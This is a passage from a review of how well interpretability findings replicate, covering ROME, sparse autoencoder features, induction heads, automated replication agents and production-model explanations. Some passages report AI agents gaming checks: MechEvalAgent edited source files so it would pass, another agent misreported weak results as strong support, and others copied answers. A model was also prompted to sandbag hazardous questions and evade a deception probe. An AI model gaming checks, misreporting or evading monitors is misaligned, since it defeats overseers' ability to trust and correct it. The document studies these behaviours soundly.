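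They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

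Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs detect the subject and retrieve facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies the answer to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

#### Editing as confirmation

To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by altering one MLP. ROME treats a weight matrix *W* as a memory. The activations for a subject act as a key *k*, and multiplying *W* by *k* retrieves a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes *W* so that the key retrieves it. In the simplest case, the new matrix is

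*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, as required. The full version also accounts for typical keys from Wikipedia text, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

Across 7,500 edited facts in GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits carried over best to new wordings when Meng and colleagues applied them at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This roughly matched the causal tracing, and they took it as confirmation that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

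#### Testing the match fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this match was between averages. If editing works by changing the place where a fact is stored, the layer that tracing identifies for each fact should be a good place to edit that fact. They tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right.

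Tracing suggested that many of these facts were outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Some appeared to be in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20. To measure the success of an edit, Hase and colleagues calculated how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it had achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

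If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or 99%. ROME's average score at layer 6, its default layer for this model, was also 99%. But the average was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last one.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor could explain:

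| What the prediction uses | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| The layer edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are partly due to how well ROME works. If nearly every edit scores above 96%, tracing has little variation left to explain, and much of the layer's influence probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the original inference remains unsupported. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and a different way of locating facts, and reached the same conclusion. They also tried editing by further training one layer or five adjacent layers.

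They then changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. They erased a true fact, strengthened it, or restored the model's answer to the noisy question, instead of inserting a false fact. Across all these tasks and editing methods, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore a correct answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely resembles the tracing procedure but has little practical use.

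#### What remains of the claim

Hase and colleagues confirmed that ROME edits facts successfully, and they did not dispute the tracing measurements. But successful editing does not show where a fact is stored, because editing other layers works almost as well. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

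This partly agrees with the conjecture that any middle MLP could hold a fact, although edits also succeeded outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing showed that the subject's last token is important, and ROME also works best there on average. In their view, tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact, while editing measures where a change can alter the answer. They tested only short English statements of fact and two models, so the relationship might differ for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models.

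Researchers have continued to use both methods. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a toy transformer with two layers, found a larger effect in the first MLP, and edited that one. The result is consistent with Meng and colleagues' averages but adds little support, because the model has only two layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended the work to Mamba, a language model without attention heads, and measured ROME's success at different layers in both Mamba and Pythia. This is the safer way to choose a layer for editing, because it doesn't assume that tracing will predict how well an edit will work.

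### Sparse autoencoder features as readable, steerable concepts

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. According to Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, its two main claims are that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models and that people can use these features to steer the models.

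The features in the Anthropic study included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and more abstract ones for sycophantic praise and errors in computer code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing a feature at a chosen strength while the model ran. For example, when asked how to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk". With a feature for transit infrastructure set to five times its maximum activation, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

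Anthropic's researchers had also said they believed a complete set of features would be orders of magnitude larger than the roughly 34 million in their largest SAE. In earlier work on a small model, they had written that some features might not have a single meaning or a clear interpretation. In a later Anthropic study of steering, Durmus and colleagues treated the automatically written feature descriptions as hypotheses.

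#### What the replication reproduced

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly because they had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals. Ronge and colleagues instead used the open model Llama 3.1 8B with the public Llama Scope SAEs, which covered all 32 layers with 32,768 features in each. The largest Anthropic SAE had about a thousand times as many features as one of these SAEs, all for one point in the middle of the model. The replication therefore assumed that similar features occur in both models.

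Their main example was feature 9463 in layer 18, which a language model had described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and also on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the same passage. Ronge and colleagues then wrote sentences in four categories, ranging from those unrelated to coffee to those clearly about it. Both the average and the maximum activation rose from each category to the next.

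Steering also worked. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the coffee feature strengthened it chose coffee. When prompted about a product from Brazil that belongs to a Swedish breakfast, the unsteered model answered "100% Arabica coffee", but with the feature suppressed it answered "100% natural" and went on to discuss vitamins. Steering with features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also had roughly the effects expected from their descriptions. Ronge and colleagues concluded that they had reproduced Anthropic's basic results and that steering worked best in the middle layers.

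#### What proved fragile

Many other features did not match their descriptions. Feature 30028 in layer 29 was described as "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature described as "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography. Another, supposedly for Morocco, responded to "morsel" and "morals".

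These features behaved consistently. The coffin feature responded to "coff" in the input and suppressed it in the output, so only its description was wrong. A better description could fix the problem without a new SAE.

Other descriptions were too vague to tell features apart. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee, with descriptions that mentioned drinks, cafés or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose a list of ten terms to fit each description and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The intended feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, while guessing would get one right on average. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

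Some features were active on almost all tokens. One in layer 15, supposedly about climate change, was active on 96.67% of tokens, which a user who saw only its description would not know.

Steering also depended on how strongly the researchers pushed a feature. In the table, a coefficient of zero would leave the model unchanged:

| Description of the feature | Prompt | Coefficient | First answer |
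|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer |
| | | 2 | Tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | A margarita |
| | | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 | Hot tea |
| | | 8 | Hot tea, with the grammar starting to break down |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | Hummingbird |
| | | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

Durmus and colleagues found that moderate steering, with coefficients between −5 and 5, hardly affected a model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that this shows only that the model still works, since steering a feature that does nothing would also leave the score unchanged.

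#### How much weight the failures carry

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and did not estimate how many features fail, so the paper can't show whether 5% or 50% of descriptions are wrong. The failures it reports do show that a description can't be trusted without a check. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use SAEs in safety-critical systems.

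The steering examples are also weaker evidence than the activation examples. A language model's output is partly random, and Ronge and colleagues used one fixed seed throughout. The tennis feature might have caused the change from baseball to soccer, or the unsteered model might often have answered soccer with another seed. Sampling twenty answers at each coefficient would have helped distinguish these possibilities. The robin result is more persuasive because it was the same at three coefficients.

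The replication also doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet's features have the same faults. It used a smaller model, a much smaller SAE and a different program for writing descriptions, and each of these could have made the results worse. But Anthropic's own data support one of the main criticisms. Feature descriptions are usually based on activation, and according to Ronge and colleagues, a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a feature's activation was a much poorer guide to its effect on the output than an estimate based on attribution.

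The original demonstrations therefore replicated, but the tests contradicted the broader reading that a feature's description is a reliable guide to what the feature represents and what steering will do. Other tests had already weakened the claim that SAE features are a model's own units of computation by showing that features can look meaningful even in random networks and can change with the SAE's seed.

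#### Practical tests

An SAE could still be useful if its features helped people do something better than they could without it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training some probes on SAE features and others directly on a model's activations, using 113 datasets. They concentrated on difficult conditions: few examples, one answer much rarer than the other, some wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Readable features could plausibly help in these conditions by directing the probe to meaningful concepts.

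Probes on SAE features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, so the researchers compared two toolkits, one with only standard methods and one that also included SAE probes. For every dataset, they chose the best method from each toolkit. Adding SAE probes did not consistently improve the results. The researchers also found that simpler methods could expose faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data about as well as SAEs, which had initially seemed good at this.

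A team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Simple probes on the model's activations did better than probes on SAE features. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though they did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

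In both studies, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. A standard probe can then learn the concept directly, whereas an SAE may have split it over several features or lost part of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, and argue that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, for example when they want ideas about which properties of a text predict how readers will respond. They can then test those ideas without the SAE, so a feature with a bad description would waste time but would not necessarily lead to a false conclusion.

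### Induction heads

Some findings have replicated much better, including the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "7 K 3 Q" and later "7", the head attends to the "K" that followed the first "7" and makes "K" more likely to come next. It usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with information about the token before it. This lets the induction head find a token that came after a "7".

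Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in small transformers in 2021. Olsson and colleagues then looked for induction heads in 34 transformers of various sizes and found them in models with at least two layers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Wang and colleagues also found some in GPT-2 small, where they form one of the groups of heads in the circuit for indirect object identification.

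Induction heads are easier to confirm than a coffee feature because their definition specifies what to measure. A researcher can generate a random sequence of 50 tokens, repeat it, and measure how much attention each head gives to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. In the second half of the sequence, a head that spread its attention evenly would give that token only about 1–2%, so a strong induction head is easy to recognise. Testing every head in the model leaves little room for selecting attractive examples. Random tokens also make it unlikely that the model is reproducing a memorised phrase.

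The mechanism needs two heads in successive layers, so a one-layer transformer should not be able to form it. This prediction could easily have been wrong, but Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of its input. This claim is harder to confirm. The researchers could remove the heads from small models without MLPs and measure how much the ability declined, but for large models their evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same point in training.

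## Systematic attempts to replicate interpretability research

No known study has tested a representative sample of interpretability findings to measure what share replicate. Most of the retests described so far examined claims that were already famous or that someone had reason to doubt. Replication counts for AI research in general, including one that covered 30 papers, provide little evidence about research on explanations.

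Researchers would need a fairly large random sample of findings to estimate the replication rate with any precision. If 30 of 50 randomly chosen findings replicated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 46% to 74%. If 6 of 10 replicated, it would run from about 26% to 88%.

Many informal replications exist, but they are hard to count. Lan and colleagues note that researchers discuss them in blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private correspondence, where others may never find them and they can disappear. A researcher who reruns a colleague's experiment and gets the same result also has little reason to write it up.

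### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has produced peer-reviewed replications since 2018. Participants, many of them students on university courses, choose a paper from a major conference, test its main claims and submit a report. Accepted reports from earlier editions appeared in ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research, and those from more recent editions in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

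Replication reports on explanation methods often test several claims from one paper and reach different verdicts on them. Midavaine and colleagues (2024) retested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which convert an existing network into one that bases its predictions on readable concepts such as "stripes". They generally reproduced the claims that the conversion preserves accuracy and doesn't require a labelled collection of concepts, but could not reproduce the claim that people can correct the model by editing its concepts.

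Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2024) retested a method that explains an agent's decision by pointing to the episodes in its training data that influenced it. The original code was incomplete, so they rewrote most of the experiments. They found at least partial support for three of the four main claims. They could not support the fourth claim, that people can correctly identify the episodes behind a decision, because the original experiment with human participants had been too limited.

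Both reports are useful to anyone who wants to use these methods, but the success rate across all such reports would not be the replication rate for the field as a whole. Participants choose their own papers, and someone with a few weeks and one graphics card will probably choose a paper with working code and a small model. Suppose half of all papers come with code and 80% of those replicate, compared with 40% of the rest. The true rate is then 60%, but if nine in ten participants choose a paper with code, they will find a rate of 76% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%). Participants who look for results they distrust would lower the figure.

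### Checking the code as well as the paper

Reviewers of a conference paper seldom run its code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent called MechEvalAgent to do this for interpretability research. It reads the paper or report, runs the code and works through a list of yes-or-no checks in three groups:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, for example, and whether the work reports any measure of uncertainty.
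- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and does what the description says, and whether a fresh attempt without access to the original report gives results within 5% of the published ones.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding also holds for at least one example on another model and on new data.

They tried it on 30 pieces of research. Ten were code repositories from human researchers' own projects, most of which were published papers. One of these was ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. AI agents produced the other 20. In ten of these, an agent tested a known result, such as the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), and in the other ten, it investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

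More than 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These figures mix two kinds of research, and only the human-written repositories bear on the published literature:

| | Human-written repositories | Agents testing known results | Agents on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checks passed, on average | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
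| Passed the check on statistical uncertainty | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the human judge | 80.5% | 86.4% | 80.5% |
| Average time the human judge needed | 3.35 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours |

Bai and colleagues found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the 30 repositories, which means at least 28. They give no separate figure in the text for the ten human-written repositories, but at least eight of these must have had a failure, because at most two of the 30 had none.

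#### What a failed check means

A failed reproducibility check does not mean that a finding is false, so the eight-out-of-ten figure may be less alarming than it sounds. One check fails if a block of code repeats an earlier calculation without adding anything, and another fails if a block doesn't contribute to the project's goal. A repository could fail both and still reproduce the published results exactly.

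The paper describes more serious failures in human-written work. A project on erasing concepts from language models reported tests with probes and adversarial attacks, but its repository contained no code for either. A project on how language models track characters' beliefs included a notebook file that would not open. Outsiders therefore can't repeat part of either project, but this too leaves open whether the findings are correct.

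The scoring rule also makes failures more likely. MechEvalAgent ran each evaluation three times, and a check counted as passed only if it passed every time. There are ten reproducibility checks, plus one that applies only to work with a demonstration. If each check had an independent 2% chance of failing by mistake in each run, a faultless repository would have a 45% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98³⁰). Real mistakes are probably less independent, since most checks gave the same result in all three runs more than 90% of the time. When Bai and colleagues counted a failure only if it occurred in at least two runs, agreement with the human judges rose to 89.4%.

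Passing is not strong evidence either, because a finding needs only one successful example to pass the check on other models and one to pass the check on new data. The human judges sometimes thought this too lenient, for instance when the agent had only confirmed that early layers played a similar role in another model. All the generalizability failures were in human-written repositories, but Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to demonstration code that worked with only one type of model.

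#### How good the judge is

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the human judges found (77%), and reported 51 that they had not. Some of these 51 were clearly real. In one project where the human judge had noticed nothing wrong, a research agent had claimed to evaluate a circuit on a dataset but had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the report.

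It is less certain that all 51 extra problems were real. The judges were three members of the team that built MechEvalAgent, and only one of them examined each piece of research. They rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but no outsider checked the extra problems. Some come from differences of interpretation. For example, the agent and the humans agreed in only 30–40% of cases on the check for repeated code. The per-project averages in an appendix to the paper also add up to about 137 extra problems, not 51, perhaps because one count uses a single run and the other uses all three.

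One of the 20 problems that only humans found required an understanding of the claim to detect. A research agent had reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as if it applied to a whole multilingual task, when it came from the translation part alone. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files.

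The agent agreed with the humans far more often when it could run the code. A version that could only read the report and another that could read the code but not run it agreed with them about 45% of the time on average, and both failed too many projects. An AI reviewer that only reads papers would therefore give a poor estimate of how much of the literature is reproducible.

### Second Look Research

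Second Look Research publishes open replications of interpretability and AI safety research. In the summer of 2026 it ran a fellowship in which participants repeated published experiments, often on newer or more capable models than the original researchers used.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* is a replication of a finding that Lindsey published in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked a model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The model's activations more closely resembled those for the word when Lindsey had told it to think about the word.

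The fellows could not rerun the experiment on Claude because its activations are not public, so they tested the claim on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 270 million and 235 billion parameters. The procedure had three steps:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word, record the activations just before it answers, and subtract the average for other words. The result is a direction that represents the word.
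2. Tell the model to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about the word.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the direction and the model's activations in each layer as it processes the sentence.

They compared the similarities with those for unrelated words such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope". This is a stricter baseline than zero, because two unrelated words can have somewhat similar directions.

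The effect appeared in all 14 models. It was much smaller when the prompt only mentioned the word ("There is such thing as..." or "There is no such thing as..."), so the word's presence in the prompt doesn't fully explain it. Lindsey also observed that the word's representation faded by the final layer in more recent Claude models. The fellows only partly replicated this, seeing it most clearly in the two largest Qwen models and not at all in the Tulu models.

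Lindsey had also found a larger effect in older and less capable Claude models. The fellows saw no clear relationship with size, though they had too few models in each family to rule one out.

A few activations in the Gemma models are so large that they dominate the similarity measure. The fellows removed this distortion by subtracting the average activation on prompts that contained no such word. Without the correction, the Gemma results were very noisy, and a team that skipped it might have reported a failed replication.

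The replication supports the effect but weakens the case that it is a sign of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. The fellows doubt that interpretation because the effect occurs in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They prefer Lindsey's earlier suggestion that the instruction simply marks the sentence for certain attention heads to attend to. Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since they did not look for the heads involved.

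The fellows also tested whether models could evade a deception probe by controlling their activations. They told Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects and to conceal that it was doing so, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 22%. When they also told it to suppress any sign of deception in its activations, it kept giving wrong answers, but the probe detected the deception about as well as before. Results were similar for Qwen3-14B. However, prompting is a weak form of attack, and a model trained to evade a probe might do better.

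Second Look also reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those in the original work. These experiments study the text a model writes rather than its activations, so they are at the edge of interpretability research.

The fellowship's results aren't a representative sample either. Second Look chose papers that matter for AI safety, which could bias the results in either direction. It decided against a full replication of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated training data, because other researchers had already replicated that result and the original code was good. Leaving out a replication that would probably have succeeded lowers the fellowship's apparent replication rate.

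Second Look's experience helps explain why replications are rare. Several of the original codebases were incomplete or private, or used settings that differed from those in the paper. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering. But Second Look estimated that running an existing replication on another model would usually cost no more than $5,000, and it planned to try this in the autumn.

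### Agents that test a claim from scratch

If AI agents could replicate findings reliably, replicating a large random sample would become practical. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that propose hypotheses about AI models, run experiments and check the results. To evaluate the system's experiments, the researchers selected 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics and gave it one claim from each. The system could not see the papers or their code, so it had to design its own test of each claim.

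Three human experts scored each attempt on four criteria. Mechanist scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for the design of its experiments, 92.2% for carrying them out and 86.5% for analysing the results. Claude Code, a general programming agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower when given the same claims, and an earlier system called AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower. Two language models also judged the attempts and ranked the systems in the same order, though with smaller gaps.

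These percentages measure how well the systems ran the experiments, not how often the papers' claims replicated. A carefully run experiment that contradicted the paper could still score highly if the system gave a plausible reason for the discrepancy. Readers would need a separate verdict on each of the 16 claims to know how many held up.

The comparison between systems also shows how easily an automated replication can fail for reasons unrelated to the original paper. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and misplaced files, and ended with only a minimal experiment. For one claim, Claude Code used a different method from the one the claim required. It also steered models at a fixed strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. Steering can fail because the strength is wrong, as the coffee-feature replication illustrated, so a negative result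 from Claude Code would have been weak evidence against the claim.

### Agents that remember the answer

Automated replication can also appear to succeed because a language model was trained on the original paper, or on many discussions of it, and repeats the conclusion without testing it. A researcher who sees only that conclusion could mistake recall for independent confirmation.

Haklay and colleagues encountered this problem with their agent for explaining circuit components. The agent received 20 example prompts for each circuit and made an average of about 14 tool calls (requests for an experiment or other information) per component. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well. But Haklay and colleagues found that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could guess some of the published analyses from superficial clues, in addition to showing the signs of memorisation described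 earlier.

Guessing is easy when the task suggests the answer, as the indirect object identification (IOI) task does. An agent that guesses that one component copies a name and another detects the repeated name may be right without having learned anything from its experiments.

Haklay and colleagues also gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step. The model performed about as well this way as the agent that designed its own experiments. A good match with the published account is therefore poor evidence of skilful investigation. The comparison doesn't prove that either version relied on memory, because the fixed results may have been sufficient.

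In one case in Bai and colleagues' study, a research agent appears to have ignored its own results. The agent set out to find the IOI circuit and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But the circuit it had tested retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have drawn on memories of the published work. A reader who checked only the conclusion would have counted this as a successful replication.

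The scale of the problem probably varies between fields. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate astrophysics papers, measured memorisation rates below 9%, though it cautions that the true rate could be higher. Its tasks often require particular numerical values, which are harder to guess than the role of an attention head. Copying was a more obvious danger. When the researchers left the answers in the manuscript, some agents copied them instead of doing the calculations and scored at least 15–20% higher.

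Researchers can make recall less useful by testing the agent on claims published after its training data ends. They can also ask the agent for its answer before it runs any experiments and see whether the experiments change that answer. A stronger test would be to alter the network so that the published explanation is no longer true. An agent that still reported it would be relying on memory or guesswork. Haklay and colleagues propose avoiding published answers altogether and testing whether components that the agent describes as having the same function can replace one another in the network.

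### Whether any finding has stood the test of time

In the absence of a measured rate, people have drawn very different conclusions from the same history. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, wrote that interpretability findings had often caused excitement but that "so far, none have stood the test of time". They supported this with five examples, which the table compares with the retests:

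| Example | Their objection | Comparison with the retests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Neurons often respond to unrelated things, and images that nobody has selected are hard to interpret | True of many neurons, but the curve detectors held up on blindly labelled photographs and drawn curves |
| Saliency maps | The maps barely change when layers of the network are randomised | True of guided backpropagation, but the plain gradient and GradCAM passed the original test |
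| Neurons in BERT | A neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset | True, but the example comes from a study designed to expose this problem, not from a finding that later failed |
| A circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model | It took months to find and worked less well when the task's format changed slightly | This suggests an incomplete explanation, not a wrong one |
| Sparse autoencoders | A simple baseline was better at detecting harmful intent | True, but this concerns their usefulness, and the basic feature extraction and steering have replicated |

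Some interpretability findings have replicated. Researchers have found induction heads in dozens of models. Curve detectors have also replicated, though the evidence covers fewer neurons in a single network. Claims that went beyond the measurements have held up less well, such as the claim that causal tracing shows where to edit a fact.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the research has brought almost no practical benefit and can't be expected to bring much, because an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of a very large model. They think the omitted details include the unusual cases in which safety problems often arise. Replication can't answer this objection, because an explanation of one attention head could replicate perfectly in every model and still not help predict what a model will do in an emergency.

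They instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It involves looking for meaning in patterns across many neurons and using those patterns to change a model's behaviour. It also explains a model through its activations, so it counts as interpretability in the sense used here and has to pass the same tests. The essay lists several uses for it but doesn't report any independent replications.

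Three months later, Potts (2025) answered sceptics of the field in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He did not name the essay, and his argument is about usefulness rather than replication. He recommended judging research claim by claim rather than dismissing a whole area, and cited several cases where interpretability had led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to develop a leading image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads contributed to the design of H3 and BASED, language models that work differently from standard transformers.

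Potts's best example is induction heads, because the mechanism has replicated and proved useful. It counts against the claims that nothing has lasted and that the returns are close to zero. His other examples are weaker evidence that explanations are correct, because an engineer can get a good idea from a mistaken explanation, and a better classifier doesn't prove that the saliency maps behind it were faithful. Potts also defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal studies of how networks behave, which makes it easier to credit the field with successes.

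Potts nearly agrees with the critics on safety. He wrote that interpretability was not yet close to making AI safer and that he had no success story to offer. His example was the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions, without finding a circuit or set of activations responsible for it. If he had to assess the risk of releasing a model, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

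## Reproducing explanations in production systems

A researcher replicating a published finding usually works with a fixed model, but the models companies use in daily business often change. Suppose a lender's model refuses an application on 3 March, and on 10 April the applicant asks why. By then the lender may have retrained the model, corrected a fault in the code that calculates income, updated its software and changed the score needed for approval. Running an explanation method on the current model would explain only how that model treats the application, which it might even approve. To answer the applicant, the lender needs the model, data, code and settings from 3 March.

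Such changes are routine. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes training as only one of many interlocking steps in a deployed system and notes that companies often retrain periodically as fresh data arrive. According to *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), these systems are also prone to silent faults, such as a few corrupted or outdated features. The model keeps making predictions despite these faults, so the true reason for the March refusal could be a fault that nobody noticed at the time.

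### A neural network and its canary

In *Interpretability and Reproducability in Production Machine Learning Applications*, Ghanta, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) proposed running a simpler model, a decision tree, beside the neural network that makes the decisions. The tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions that a person can read, such as whether an applicant has missed more than two payments. They call the tree a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. The system gives both models the same inputs and compares their predictions. While the two agree, the tree's questions serve as an explanation of the network's prediction.

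The system compares the models with each other because it usually lacks the true outcomes. A lender, for example, learns only months later whether a customer repaid a loan, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The system can count disagreements between the models immediately, but it needs these outcomes to calculate the network's current accuracy.

For yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of the models is wrong whenever they disagree. This gives a lower limit on their errors:

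network's error rate + tree's error rate ≥ share of cases on which they disagree

If two models disagree on 30% of applications, at least one of them must be wrong on 15% or more, but the comparison doesn't show which one. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

The slides that accompany the paper show how much the error can depend on the incoming data, which here describe the load that users place on a computer service. Training used "flash" load, in which crowds of users arrive suddenly. The error was 0.01 on the same kind of load but 0.77 on "Poisson" load, in which users arrive independently of one another at some average rate.

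*Predicting SLA Violations in Real Time using Online Machine Learning* (2015) shows how different two loads on a service can be. It tested a video service with a flash-crowd load that started at 5 new viewers a minute and peaked at random moments, about ten times an hour. In another load, the arrival rate rose and fell smoothly between 10 and 50 viewers a minute over each hour. Viewers stayed for an average of one minute, so the smooth load had roughly 10 to 50 viewers at any time, while the flash-crowd load could have only about 5 between peaks. A model trained on one of these loads would have had few training examples of the ordinary conditions in the other.

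The meaning of 0.77 depends on what the error measures. If it is the share of cases on which the network and the canary disagreed, the canary could explain only 23% of the network's predictions on the new load. If it is the share of yes-or-no predictions that were wrong, the model did worse than guessing. In both cases, a test on the familiar load would not have revealed the problem. Some other pairs of loads in the table don't follow this pattern, so a change of load does not always cause such a failure. *ML Health* (2019), which used a different type of model to predict violations of a telecom service agreement, also describes the effects of changed conditions as unpredictable.

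Agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence about reasons than about predictions. As the earlier comparison of model types showed, two models often use different features to make the same prediction. The network might refuse an applicant because of debt while the tree refuses the same applicant because of missed payments. A lender that used the tree to explain the network's decision would then give the applicant the wrong reason. Rerunning the network with only the number of missed payments changed would show whether missed payments affected its decision.

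### A dated record of changes

The other part of the proposal is a chronological record of datasets, pipelines, models, user actions and logs. A pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into predictions. To explain the refusal of 3 March, an investigator would find the prediction in the logs, identify the model and pipeline that produced it, and trace the model back to its training data. User actions belong in the record because an employee may have approved a new model or changed the approval score that morning.

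The order of events also helps when predictions start to change. If the network and the canary began to disagree on 1 March, and an engineer had altered the income calculation the night before, the investigator would check that change first. The timing alone doesn't prove that the new calculation caused the disagreement, since the applicants may have changed that week too. The investigator could separate the two explanations by running the old and new calculations on the same applications.

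*Model Governance*, by Sridhar, Subramanian and colleagues, presents a related framework for tracking who and what contributed to each prediction. Five of its six authors also worked on Ghanta and colleagues' paper.

The team worked at ParallelM, a Californian company that sold tools for this problem. Datanami's *ParallelM Aims to Close the Gap in ML Operationalization* (2018) reported that the company's software managed canary models and saved snapshots of models and data for later analysis. An adviser to ParallelM told Datanami that wrong predictions could cost the clients of one advertising customer $20,000 an hour. DataRobot (2019), a larger company in the same business, announced in June 2019 that it had acquired ParallelM.

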